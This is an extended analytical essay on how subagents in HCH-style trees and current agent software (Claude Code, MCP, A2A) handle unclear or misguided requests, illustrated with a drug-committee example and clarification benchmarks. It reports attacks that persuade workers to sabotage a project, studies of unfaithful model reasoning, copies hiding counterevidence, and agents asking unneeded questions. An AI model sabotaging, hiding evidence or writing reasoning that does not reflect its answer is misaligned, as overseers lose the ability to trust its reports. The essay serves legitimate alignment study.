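A tree of subcalls shouldn't copy every detail of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* describes the protocol's Python software, which accepts the string only if the second request has the same arguments as the first. This stops someone from reusing the string with a different request. The client can therefore supply a missing detail, as the price request requires, but can't correct the request itself. A chair who learned that the trial had no placebo group would have to start a new call to ask about the patients on A. Parents and children in a tree have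 less reason to distrust each other, so the parent could send the corrected question with the old transcript.

### Follow-up messages to a saved agent

In strong HCH, the parent can send a second message to a copy that has already replied, so the parent doesn't have to repeat the transcript. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's views that he endorsed as reasonable, adds that the copies can message one another directly and share an external memory. It also says that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, in which copies only split and answer questions, although Christiano uses it to mean the strong version.

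Ought describes how follow-up messages would work using pointers, which are references that a worker can pass on without opening what they refer to. Creating an agent gives the parent a pointer, @1. When the parent sends @1 a message, it gets a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after that exchange. The first pointer still works, so the parent can go back and send a different message.

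The chair could use this to test both meanings of "cheaper." After the child asks which measure to use, the chair sends "per course" to @2 and learns that B is cheaper, then sends "per patient" to @2 and learns that A is cheaper. Since both messages go to the same saved state, the second reply can't depend on the first. The chair could also pass @2 to a colleague, who could ask the child about its sources.

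Ought points out that nobody can save and reload a person's state of mind. With human workers, a different person would read the saved workspace and continue, so the method would again rely on a transcript. Software can save a language model's conversation exactly, so strong HCH is easier to build with models than with people.

A parent can also give its child a pointer to itself, so that the child can ask a saved copy of the parent without taking up the parent's own time. But if the copy answers "per patient," the original parent doesn't learn that anyone asked. It may have been thinking of the price per course, and it won't notice the misunderstanding if the child only replies that A is cheaper. The child should therefore include the copy's answer in its reply: "Per patient, which is what your copy told me you wanted, A is cheaper."

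### Looking at the parent's workspace

Ought proposes another way for the child to learn what its parent wants, which it calls reflection. A worker can run a command that turns the tree of workspaces into data that it or its children can examine. Ought proposes this mainly because a computation can go wrong even when no worker makes a mistake that is visible in its own workspace. If the data includes the workspaces above the child, the child can read those workspaces instead of asking. In Ought's example, a child that wants to know which unit would be most useful starts a subcall with access to its ancestors.

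The worker that received "List B's common side effects in adults" could open the parent's workspace and find that the committee is deciding about the children's ward, without waiting for anyone or taking up the chair's time. But nothing in the request would prompt it to look.

Reflection can find only what somebody has written down. Ought acknowledges this limit by saying the idea depends on workers' private thoughts mattering little. If the chair wrote "cheaper" without having chosen a measure, the child could read every workspace in the tree and not find one, whereas a question would make the chair choose. Reflection is most useful when the parent has the information but left it out of the request.

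Opening the ancestors' workspaces also takes more of the child's attention than reading a well-written request. Suppose the workspaces contain 4,000 words, and the parent could have explained the purpose in two sentences totaling 40 words. If more than one child in a hundred opens the workspaces, sending the purpose with every request takes less reading overall. The child can read less by giving a pointer to a subcall, which reads the workspaces and returns one sentence, but the subcall still has to read all 4,000 words.

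Stored answers are harder to reuse when every request states a different purpose, and pointers help with this. In Ought's design, a worker's action can be reused whatever a pointer refers to, as long as the worker didn't open it. If a child answers "What is 300 × 5019?" without opening the pointer to its parent's workspace, its answer can be reused for any parent in the tree that asks the same question. Only answers from children that open the pointer need to be stored separately.

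Checking a tree too large for anyone to read is itself a large task that the workers would have to split up. Ought suspects a circular problem, because a tree may need reflection to fix the flaws in how it splits up work, and may not be able to reflect well until those flaws are fixed.

### Workspaces that stay open

In all of these designs, a workspace closes when its worker replies. Ought also describes persistent workspaces, which stay open so that later workers can improve them. Each worker sees one workspace and either makes a small change or passes. If the change affects the reply, the program updates the parent's workspace and marks it as stale, meaning someone needs to look at it again. If the change affects the wording of a subquestion, the program marks the child's workspace as stale.

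Suppose that the committee's workspace already contains B's side effects in adults, and a later worker notices the mismatch and changes "adults" to "children." The program would then proceed as follows:

1. It marks the side-effects workspace as stale.
2. A worker replaces the adult list with one for children.
3. The program copies the new list to the committee's workspace and marks that as stale.
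4. A worker reconsiders the recommendation.

In a ten-level tree where each person asks ten subquestions, correcting a question on the eighth level could affect at most 110 workspaces below it and seven above it, out of more than a billion.

This makes mistakes easier to repair, because a later worker who opens the workspace can object even if the first one didn't. No worker sees more than one workspace, so the program has to decide which to open next. Ought suggests that looping over all of them might eventually produce good answers, but expects the choice to greatly affect efficiency. If a worker changed one word in a tree of a billion workspaces, a loop would take a long time to return to that workspace.

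Persistence also means that no answer is final. If the hospital buys B on Monday and the corrected list reaches the committee on Tuesday, the correction is too late. The program therefore needs a rule for when an answer is ready to use, such as requiring that no workspace below it is stale.

### Budgets and endless exchanges

Two copies could keep asking each other questions forever. If the child asks what "cheaper" means and the parent replies "less expensive," the child may well ask again. When a commenter asked whether HCH has a single well-defined answer, Christiano acknowledged a general form of this problem, replying that if the chain of questions never ends, specifying the human isn't enough to determine the result.

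Richard Kennaway, another commenter, proposed that Hugh ask only questions "smaller" than the one he received. Applied strictly, this would forbid the repeated call, because a request with a transcript attached is longer than the original. Designers can keep the guarantee by counting exchanges. Each call carries a count of the exchanges left, the parent lowers it by one each time it answers, and the child can't ask when the count reaches zero.

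The Python software for the Model Context Protocol stops after ten rounds of questions by default and reports an error. Its documentation warns that a tool can use up all ten by accident if its question includes the current time. The question then changes every round, so the server treats the previous answer as out of date and asks again. In a tree, such an error would waste everything the child had learned. Telling the child when it has reached its last call would be better, because it could then state an assumption and answer, or return a failure with a reason.

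Even a low limit on clarifying questions can lead to many calls if exchanges multiply down the tree. Suppose each child can ask three questions, and so can receive up to four calls. If every call sends out the child's subquestions again, a subquestion at the bottom of the ten-level tree could be asked 4⁹ times, or 262,144. If each child asks its clarifying questions before it delegates anything, only its last call sends out subquestions, and no subquestion is asked more than four times. Notes also reduce repetition, because a child that has to ask late can return the answers it has already collected.

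The extra calls also have to come out of a budget. In Ought's scheme, a child's reply includes how much of its budget it used, and the parent keeps the rest. If a child receives 50 calls and immediately returns a question, it uses only its own call, and the parent can give the other 49 to the next child.

A parent that gives away its entire budget at the start can't repeat a call until some of it comes back. If it has ten children and each has a 10% chance of asking a question, three calls in reserve will be enough about 99% of the time. That assumes the children's doubts are independent, but a parent that writes "cheaper" in all ten requests could get ten questions at once.

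A child may also run out of budget before it finishes. Ought's persistent workspaces would let the parent increase the budget later, which would mark the child's workspace as stale so that someone continues the work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handles this more simply. According to Anthropic, when a subagent reaches its turn limit, the program marks its report as partial, and the parent can tell the subagent to continue.

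### Questions the parent can't answer

The parent may not know the answer either. In the basic design, it then has to end its work and return the question to its own parent. Suppose that only the chair knows which measure of price the committee wants, and that the worker comparing prices is three levels below. The request goes down through three calls, the question comes back up through three replies, and the answer goes down through three more calls, for a total of six calls instead of three.

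The two workers in between also need to return notes on everything else they have finished, or the second pair will have to redo it. They should reword the question too, because "Per dose, per course or per patient?" means little to a chair who asked whether to change drugs. "Does the committee want to compare the full cost per patient?" would be clearer.

In strong HCH, the worker could have a pointer to the chair and ask directly, as Garicano observed people do when they know who the right expert is. But the workers in between then miss the answer. One of them may be comparing two other drugs by cost per dose, and will combine figures that don't match. The chair should therefore send the answer to everyone on the path.

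If no worker in the tree can answer a question, it has to go to someone outside. Ought's designs mostly assume that the top question contains everything the system needs, but Ought suggests a workaround similar to the repeated call. The top question includes a pointer to all the observations the system has received from outside so far. The system returns a message to the user as its answer, and when the user responds, the program adds the response to those observations and runs the whole tree again. With persistent workspaces, it would have to redo only the parts that had used the observations.

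### What current agent software allows

Subagents in Claude Code mostly just report back. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists a tool that lets the main agent ask the user multiple-choice questions "to gather requirements or clarify ambiguity." Claude Code withholds this tool from subagents, except forks, which inherit the parent's conversation and tools. Without it, a subagent that doesn't know what "cheaper" means must state an assumption or put its question in its report. By default, subagents can create their own subagents, up to three layers deep, so a question from the lowest layer would normally pass through two other subagents and the main agent before it reached the user.

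Permission requests take a shorter path. When a background subagent needs approval to run a command, Claude Code shows the user a prompt that names the subagent. Any subagent's permission request can therefore reach the user, but its questions about what the task means cannot.

Claude Code has a form of strong HCH's follow-up messages. The parent can send a message to a finished subagent, which resumes with its full history, including its earlier reasoning. Some built-in subagents may finish without giving the parent an identifier to write to, so Anthropic advises using other kinds for work the parent will continue later. A fork resembles reflection, because it can see the conversation that led to its task. A fork that received the side-effects request would see the word "children" in that conversation.

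Claude Code also has an experimental mode, off by default, in which agents work as a team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates message one another directly, take tasks from a shared list, and can talk to the user. This mode uses significantly more tokens than a single session. Two agents that both received the word "cheaper" could message each other and agree on a meaning. Their figures would then match, but both could still be using the wrong measure if neither had asked the chair.

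Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol for agents that may belong to different companies. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that what the client has to do depends on the task's state. HexDocs' *A2A.Task.Status*, the documentation of one implementation, lists nine states, including "completed," "failed," "rejected" and "input required," which corresponds to "needs information." AG2, a framework for building agents, supports this last state by passing a remote agent's mid-task question to a function on the client's side. The function can ask a person, and the same turn continues with the reply.

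| Software | How a worker asks | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent | In its final report | The parent, which can resume it |
| Claude Code team | By message, during the task | Teammates, the lead agent or the user |
| Model Context Protocol tool | By returning "input required" | The client's user or its model |
| A2A agent | By moving the task to "input required" | The client, which can ask a person |

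Makaio, a smaller framework, is closer to the typed reply. The child has a tool for requesting input, and the waiting parent learns whether the child finished its task, failed, timed out, was cancelled or asked a question. The child can include context with its question.

None of these lists has a state for reporting a false premise or suggesting a better question. An A2A agent that found no placebo group could mark the task as completed, failed or rejected and explain why in the attached message. If it chose completed, a program that checked only the state might record the placebo request as done. Protocol designers may have good reason to keep the list short, since every client has to handle every state, but they could add a second field for the reason, which clients could ignore if they didn't need it.

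Some of this software also hides the exchange afterward. AG2's *Advanced* explains that the remote agent's question doesn't appear in the final response, and the Python client for the Model Context Protocol likewise returns only the finished result. That keeps the output tidy, but someone who later reads "A is cheaper" won't know that a person chose cost per patient as the measure unless the answer says so.

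Claude Code's teams have a step that resembles the Army's backbrief. If the lead agent is in planning mode when it creates a teammate, the teammate sends the lead a plan for approval before changing anything. But Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so a teammate that planned to compare prices per course would have its plan approved before the lead could object.

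## Subquestions that are clear but serve the wrong purpose

A worker with labeled replies, several rounds of questions and plenty of budget can still return a tidy list of side effects in adults to a committee that treats children. The label "better question proposed" helps only if the worker has a reason to choose it, and the side-effects request gives it none.

### Two committees, one request

Suppose a second hospital is also considering replacing drug A with drug B, but on an adult ward. Both committees send the same request, "List B's common side effects in adults." This is the right question for the adult ward but not for the children's ward. A stateless worker sees only the text, so apart from chance it will treat the two requests alike. If it objects, it interrupts the adult ward needlessly, and if it doesn't, the children's ward gets the wrong list.

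If the tree reuses stored answers, as Ought suggests, the two committees would receive the same reply, and the second request would never reach a worker who could object to it.

A more capable worker would do no better, because the message doesn't contain the missing fact. But any worker would be right to flag "Is B cheaper?"

To put this generally, let $f$ be the chance that the child flags a given text. If both sound and misguided senders use that text, the child catches a share $f$ of the misguided requests and raises a false alarm on the same share of the sound ones. If a share $s$ of the senders are misguided, the share of its flags that are right is

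$$\frac{sf}{sf+(1-s)f} = s$$

which is what it would get by flagging requests at random. The table shows what happens if 1,000 committees send the request and 20 of them are deciding about children.

| What the child does | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Flags half the requests | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| Always flags | 20 | 0 | 980 |

If settling a flag takes $c$ calls and a missed error wastes $R$ calls, the expected loss per request is $fc + s(1-f)R$. This is linear in $f$, so flagging only some requests is never better than both flagging all of them and flagging none. The child should flag every request if $sR > c$ and none if $sR < c$. With $c = 1$ and $R = 10$, flagging every request would take 1,000 calls, while flagging none would waste only 200. With $R = 100$, flagging none would waste 2,000 calls, so the child should flag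 every request even though 98% of its flags would be false alarms.

Real senders rarely use exactly the same words. Suppose 30% of the chairs of children's wards include a clue such as "pediatric," chairs of adult wards never do, and their messages are otherwise alike. The child can then catch 30% of the errors with no false alarms. To catch half of the errors, it would also have to flag about 29% of the sound requests. In general, the share of errors it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two groups' messages, a measure of how far two distributions differ. Here the distance is 0.3.

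The worker could write one reply that suits both committees, such as the adult list with a note that children may react differently. This makes sense when one other use is much more likely than the rest. But a list for adults could also be wrong for pregnant women, people over 80 or patients with kidney disease, and covering every possibility would bury the list in warnings.

The child could also ask, "What is this list for?" The answer would settle the matter, but the child can't tell which parents are misguided, so it would have to ask all of them. Every parent would then make a second call to supply a fact it could have included in the first.

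### Getting the missing fact to somebody who can use it

The simplest remedy is to state the purpose in the request, as armies do with commander's intent. This works only if the stated purpose includes the fact that distinguishes the two committees. "We are deciding whether to replace A with B" is true of both committees, so adding it would leave their messages identical. A chair who wasn't thinking about the patients' age when writing the request may not think of it when writing the purpose either. A form with fixed fields might help, since a chair who had to fill in "Patients: children" above a request for side effects in adults might notice the mismatch before sending it.

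The second remedy is to let the child read its ancestors' workspaces. But nothing in the subquestion prompts it to look, so the designer would have to make it look every time.

Reading more takes time and can also make answers less accurate. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave language models the same problems alone and with irrelevant material, such as a long stretch of Shakespeare. With the irrelevant material, the models' reasoning was up to 74% shorter, and they double-checked their answers less. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B got 74.5% right when it saw each problem alone and 67.8% right after the Shakespeare.

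The researchers also cut the last 64 tokens from another model's reasoning and had that model continue. The model finished within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when it saw the problem alone, 26% with 128 tokens of unrelated text and 46% with 16,000 tokens. Adding a sentence or two about purpose is therefore probably harmless. Ancestors' workspaces are more relevant than Shakespeare, but a child that reads thousands of words to find "children" may do less of the checking that would make it pause at that word.

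The third remedy is a separate call to check whether the subquestions serve the parent's purpose. The checker gets the parent's question, "Should the children's ward replace A with B?", and its list of subquestions. It can spot the word "adults" in a subquestion without looking up anything about B, and the child call that lists the side effects doesn't need to know the purpose. One check covers all of a parent's subquestions, so in a tree where each parent sends ten, the checks add about one call for every ten subquestions.

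Each checker sees only one link in the chain, though. If 1% of the subquestions that pass are still slightly off, about one chain in ten will have gone wrong somewhere after ten levels. Checkers are also copies of the parent, so they may share its blind spots. And they can spot a question that doesn't belong more easily than a missing one, such as whether B comes in a form that small children can swallow.

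### Whether a tree can find its own missing questions

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Joe Collman argued about this in the comments under Wentworth's post *The Plan*. Wentworth thinks people are optimistic about HCH because they misunderstand why bureaucracies fail. In his experience, most people in large organizations mean well, but good ways of splitting up a problem are scarce and information gets lost between the people working on it. He thinks HCH's tree of well-meaning copies would have the same trouble.

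His main claim is that if the person at the top of the tree fails to convey what they want to the level below, nothing further down can correct the mistake, because only that person knows what they want. He adds that a problem put into English is already a stand-in for the real problem. Software developers often build the wrong thing even when their boss gives them the whole problem, undivided.

Collman would have the top person pass the question unaltered to something like a scientific community, rather than split it straight away. Many teams there would try different approaches, and others would criticize the results. Workers would have pointers to their parents for context and would ask at every step whether they had misunderstood anything. He thinks HCH could devote more than 99% of its effort to such checks, which no company could afford.

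Wentworth replied that the person at the top would still have to know which checks to set up. That person could ask several independent trees, "What questions do we need to ask?" But each tree would then have to ask its own copies what it needed to ask to answer that question, and Wentworth doesn't see where the process would stop or why the resulting list would be complete. Watching the system work wouldn't help either, because nobody can notice that it missed a question without already knowing the question.

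Collman agreed that the list of things the people in the tree must do is long and unwritten, and said that this is why the scheme uses people instead of written rules. He expected a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and its own HCH to find what it needed, and thought the team was more likely to admit its limits than to return a wrong answer. He was less confident about versions that could be trained in practice, which couldn't use such elaborate structures.

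Wentworth's argument about identical text is strongest at the top of the tree, where it applies to every worker. Suppose that two hospitals both ask, "Should the children's ward replace A with B?" One wants to save money, and the other is running out of A. No number of workers given only this question can tell the hospitals apart. The best they can do is give a conditional answer: A costs less per patient, but B would do if A is in short supply. The chair can then pick the part that applies, provided that somebody in the tree thought of shortages. If the tree can send a reply and run again, the chair can also correct the question, as a doctor does after trying a prototype. Wentworth's argument implies that the workers can't make this correction themselves.

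Collman's answer is strongest at the levels below the top, where the missing fact is already somewhere in the tree. The word "children" is in the parent's workspace and can be recovered through a pointer, a checker or a second team. Sending the side-effects request to five workers would achieve nothing, since all five would see the same text. But if five teams received the committee's whole question and split it up themselves, one might ask about adults and another about children, and anyone comparing their work would see the difference.

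Redundancy helps less when the teams make the same mistakes, as copies of one model tend to do. If each of five teams independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly asking about adults, all five will do so about once in 100,000 cases. But if something such as a standard checklist that mentions only adults misleads every team in 5% of cases, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 5%.

Wentworth's regress argument proves a little too much because, as he points out, it also applies to a person thinking alone, who can't be sure of having asked every important question either. He concludes that a person can do no better than to think for a long time, and that any scheme that departs from this has to justify doing so. That is a fair standard for a system meant to replace human judgment on the hardest questions. But a hospital's committee only has to do better than its chair would in the time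 available, and a checker that catches "adults" may be enough for that.

### Keeping the child's view small for safety

Some designers deliberately limit what a worker sees. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers "attacks", messages that would make a normally helpful person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding copies of the same person is no defense, because they would all fall for the same argument. He proposes breaking every question into pieces so simple that none can contain an attack.

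He felt fairly safe about 100 million possible questions, which he thought a team could search for attacks, and quite unsafe about 10³⁰. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, by William Saunders, translates these sizes into about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. The side-effects request has seven words on its own and 46 with the two sentences of purpose that would have exposed its mistake.

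Christiano also gives a condition under which splitting a question makes it simpler, and this conflicts more directly with the child's need for context. He imagines a process that produces questions at random and counts a question as simpler the more likely it is to come up. Half the time, the process takes a random question and then picks one of the $N$ subquestions that someone would ask in answering it. If $\mu$ is the chance that a question comes up, then for a subquestion $Q'$

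$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

where the $Q_i$ are all the questions that could lead someone to ask $Q'$. The subquestion is therefore simpler than its parent as long as no single parent accounts for more than $1/(2N)$ of the sum. With 16 subquestions per question, that is 1 in 32, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. Somebody who reads "List B's common side effects in adults" should have at most a 1-in-32 chance of guessing what question lies behind it. But a child that can't guess what a question is for can't tell that it is the wrong question.

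The conflict is milder if the child needs only one fact. Suppose the chance of guessing the parent's question is 1 in 64, and half of the possible parent questions concern children's wards. Adding "for a children's ward" would double the chance to 1 in 32, still within the limit, but pasting in the parent's whole question would exceed it. The condition is only a rough guide, because Christiano was sure that his definition of simplicity wasn't the right one, and he noted that a subquestion may be simpler for other reasons.

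In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, expects workers who see only fragments of a request to become overly literal and to misread it without realizing it. He argues that people interpret requests using knowledge they can't put into words, and can apply it only when they see the whole request. In the comments, Christiano agreed that a system limited to the small set of questions he hopes to start from can't reliably detect ambiguities. He hopes the system will get better at this as amplification makes it more capable.

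Dai worries about requests with more than one meaning. The side-effects request has only one, and the child interprets it correctly, so better language understanding wouldn't solve this part of the problem.

### What answering in isolation gained and lost

The other reason to withhold context is that it can make a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that the steps it writes down are the ones that produced its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this at Anthropic on a model related to Claude 1.3, with 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question. In one, the model wrote the subquestions and answered them in a single pass. In the other, it wrote the subquestions, answered each in a fresh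 context containing only that subquestion, and then used the answers to choose an option. For "Could Scooby Doo fit in a kangaroo pouch?", one context would contain only a question about the size of an average Great Dane.

They then added a remark to each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. In a separate test, they planted a mistake in the written reasoning and measured how often the final answer changed, since a model that doesn't use its stated reasoning will give the same answer.

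| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Answers that changed after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 64.7% | 9.6% |
| Subquestions answered in one context | 85.6% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| Subquestions answered in isolation | 81.8% | 72.6% | 33.6% |

The wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 21.3 points with step-by-step reasoning, 29.1 when the model answered subquestions in one context, and 9.2 when it answered each one in isolation. Splitting the question therefore helped against the suggestion only when the model answered the subquestions without seeing it. When nobody made a suggestion, isolation was 4.2 points less accurate than step-by-step reasoning. On these figures, isolation would give more right answers only if more than about 35% of questions came with a wrong suggestion, although someone who wants to check the reasoning may accept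 the lower accuracy. In a second test of bias, where the right answer to every example in the prompt was "A," the methods hardly differed.

Some of the lost accuracy probably came from ill-posed subtasks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write subquestions that nobody could answer without the original context. Even after receiving a message that such a question couldn't be answered, the model sometimes repeated it instead of rewording it, and again got no answer.

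*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that most of the 16 frontier models it covers still write largely decorative reasoning, the problem that isolation was meant to solve. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning did better, especially in mathematics, where 91% to 93% of the DeepSeek-R1 models' steps mattered to the answer.

It is less clear whether isolation still helps. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, rebuilt the method for three newer open models and tested it on 100 questions designed to bring out social bias. One question describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which knew the material. The researchers measured the correlation between the factors a model cited and those that changed its answer. Isolated subquestions raised it from 0.78 to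 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78 and from 0.62 to 0.72 in the three models, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In the one model whose detailed counts they describe, the method didn't reduce the number of details that affected the answer without being mentioned by the model.

The proposed explanation is that the model still sees everything when it chooses the subquestions. If the wheelchair affects which questions it asks, the isolated children will answer them honestly and the bias will remain. A subquestion chosen because of bias is misguided, and the child can't notice this for the same reason it can't notice the word "adults."

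The context that misleads a child is often separate from the context it needs. If the chair writes, "We have more or less decided on B, and this is for the children's ward," the first half could bias the child's list, and the second half would correct it. The parent could pass on only the second half, but would have to know which half the child needs.

Luo and colleagues propose a program that chooses automatically which details to leave out of a question. It asks the model the question, deletes every detail that the model's explanation doesn't mention, and asks again. For one model, this cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6. The method suits details that shouldn't matter, such as a wheelchair, but it can also delete details that do matter. If a model recommended drug B without mentioning that the patients were children, the program would delete that fact, and the second answer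 could match its explanation perfectly while ignoring the patients' age.

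## Whether language models ask when a task is unclear

Even when the flaw is visible in the request, as with "cheaper," a child still has to mention it. Copies of one person don't have an employee's career to protect, and Wei Dai and John Wentworth have argued about how much that matters.

### Copies that share one goal

Wentworth thinks that credit assignment, or working out whose contribution led to a good or bad result, is a major limit on what groups can do. Dai replied that in human institutions everyone has an incentive to claim more credit than they deserve. He pointed out that economists explain inefficiency by assuming that people have different interests, and that most of the inefficiency would disappear from their models without that assumption. The people in an HCH tree all want the same thing, and in theory there is no limit on how many can work. Dai is skeptical of HCH for other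 reasons, but he asked why shared goals and unlimited workers wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth answered that most of the startups he had worked for had about 20 people who generally weren't trying to game the credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also argued that people hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and that copies of a person would too. They would avoid tests that might prove them wrong and blame a failure on somebody else's subquestion. An answer without its counterevidence also tends to spread further up the tree.

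Suppose a parent asks five copies whether drug B is safe and uses the reply that sounds most certain. If each copy independently has a 20% chance of leaving out an awkward side effect, there is a 67% chance that at least one will, and the parent will probably pick a reply that leaves it out.

Another commenter described a group house that spent hours each week early in the pandemic negotiating what people could do, then switched to charging everyone a dollar for each unit of infection risk they took. The housemates already trusted one another to be honest, but with a price they no longer had to work out how much an outing mattered to somebody else. Dai answered that this work might not be a problem for HCH, where labor is free. But free labor helps only if somebody knows there is something to work out. The request says "adults" even though the chair and the pharmacist both want the best for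 the children.

Neither argument shows how a language model will behave, because its habits come from training. Researchers have begun to measure these habits, mostly by testing whether a model asks a human user to clarify an unclear task.

### Removing details from long tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks that AI agents could already do and removed information from them. The tasks involved office work at a simulated company, fixing bugs in real software, and using various online tools. The method has four steps:

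1. A language model lists the pieces of information in a task. It sorts them into goals, constraints (what counts as "top" in "list top customers"), inputs (which file to use) and context (who "the team" is).
2. The model estimates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it.
3. A program deletes one or two pieces, favoring those that matter and are hard to guess.
4. Agents try the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the researchers call the missing detail outcome-critical. If the results vary, they call it divergent, and if the agents reliably succeed anyway, benign.

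The last step also discards tasks that have turned into a different but valid task. For example, deleting the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a valid request for all users. The side-effects request is of this kind, so the test excludes misguided subtasks by design.

The final set has 285 tasks. Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the missing details and answered only questions about them. The table shows how many runs included a question, and how many tasks the agents solved in at least one of three attempts, without and with the simulated user.

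| Model | Online tools: runs with a question | Solved without / with user | Bug fixing: runs with a question | Solved without / with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% / 74% | 81% | 69% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% / 78% | no result | no result |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% / 71% | 11% | 79% / 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% / 72% | 12% | 69% / 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% / 65% | 0% | 73% / 72% |

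With full instructions, the models solved 87% to 100% of the tool tasks, partly because the researchers chose tasks that several of them could solve. When instructions were incomplete, asking recovered a good part of the lost performance. How often a model asked depended heavily on the kind of work. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs with online tools but only 11% of runs fixing bugs, perhaps because an agent can often find a missing detail in the code. It solved the most bugs without help, but GPT-5.2, which kept asking, did even better, so the code didn't contain all the missing details.

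Among runs in which the agent asked at least one question, an automated judge found unnecessary questions in 38% for GPT-5.2, 15% to 22% for the Claude models and 8% to 12% for the Gemini models. It found that the agent had asked too little in 31% of these runs for Gemini 3 Flash and 21% for GPT-5.2. Because these figures exclude runs with no questions, they probably understate how often the Gemini models asked too little.

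The most common fault the judge found was packing several questions into one message. A person may find that annoying, but a stateless subagent should do it to save calls. Training subagents to satisfy this judge would teach them to ask one question at a time.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told that the user was in a live session waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs and completed 25.6 points more of the intermediate steps than it did without a user. When told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions thus added about nine points. A tree's designer could likewise influence how often each child asks by telling it how scarce its parent's attention is.

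In some of these tests, vague wording caused more trouble than missing information. Agents given the phrase "the file" often made a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the reference could make them notice that something was missing. "Cheaper" is vague in the same way, because it seems to have a definite meaning already.

*AM-Bench* (2026) compared several models and the agent software around them, and also found that agents asked few clarifying questions when tasks left out constraints. It advises users to say in advance which data an agent may open and which changes need approval. For example, an agent allowed to read a report may not be allowed to open the records behind it.

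In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made vague versions of real software problems and tested separately whether models noticed the vagueness, asked useful questions, and used the answers. In the best case, interaction improved performance by 74% over working without it. Testing the steps separately is useful because a model can succeed at one and fail at the next. For example, it might notice that "cheaper" is vague but ask only "Could you give me more details?" and learn nothing.

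### Ask, assume or unaware

The agents in those experiments had a tool for asking, which hinted that they might need to. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave no such hint in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations.

In a study of what people leave out of their queries, three junior researchers used one of these agents for two weeks and rewrote any query that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained something the first one lacked. Of those 176 final queries, 45% added a limit on scope, such as a period or population, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer. The study then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks.

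They sorted the agents' responses into three groups. An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of noticing. These are the results on one benchmark, ResearchQA, for queries that had lost every kind of detail they contained:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
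| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On another benchmark, DR Tulu stated an assumption 51% of the time, so the rate varies with the material. When only the scope was removed from the queries, GPT-5.4 asked a clarifying question in at most 1.7% of runs on any benchmark. The side-effects request is also missing its scope.

When agents received incomplete ResearchQA queries, their scores for covering what the complete query asked for fell by 60% to 65%. Yet their citations supported their claims about as often as before, in the two agents and two benchmarks where this could be checked. One query was about using the drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking that report against its sources might not reveal any problem.

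In three of four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it didn't notice the gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice serious gaps but overlook mild ones, which they can fill by guessing. The experiment also had no user to object to an assumption or answer a question, so replies that only asked a question presumably scored badly.

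The agents also took fewer of their search terms from the user's query and more from neither the query nor anything they had read, which suggests that the model supplied them from memory. Wen and colleagues propose tracking the share of such terms as a warning sign. In a tree of agents, the program could then flag a request that a child agent hadn't questioned. The study covered only three agents, two of which run on fairly small models.

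### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of real interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers built on Anthropic's models. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary reposted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Cosmic, a software company, reports that Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. The comparison is based on 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions reprinted by MarketNews.

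These rates are much higher than those of most of the research agents, but many of the questions weren't about unclear requests. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* lists the most common reasons Claude stopped: to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). If that mix also held on the most complex tasks, Claude asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns.

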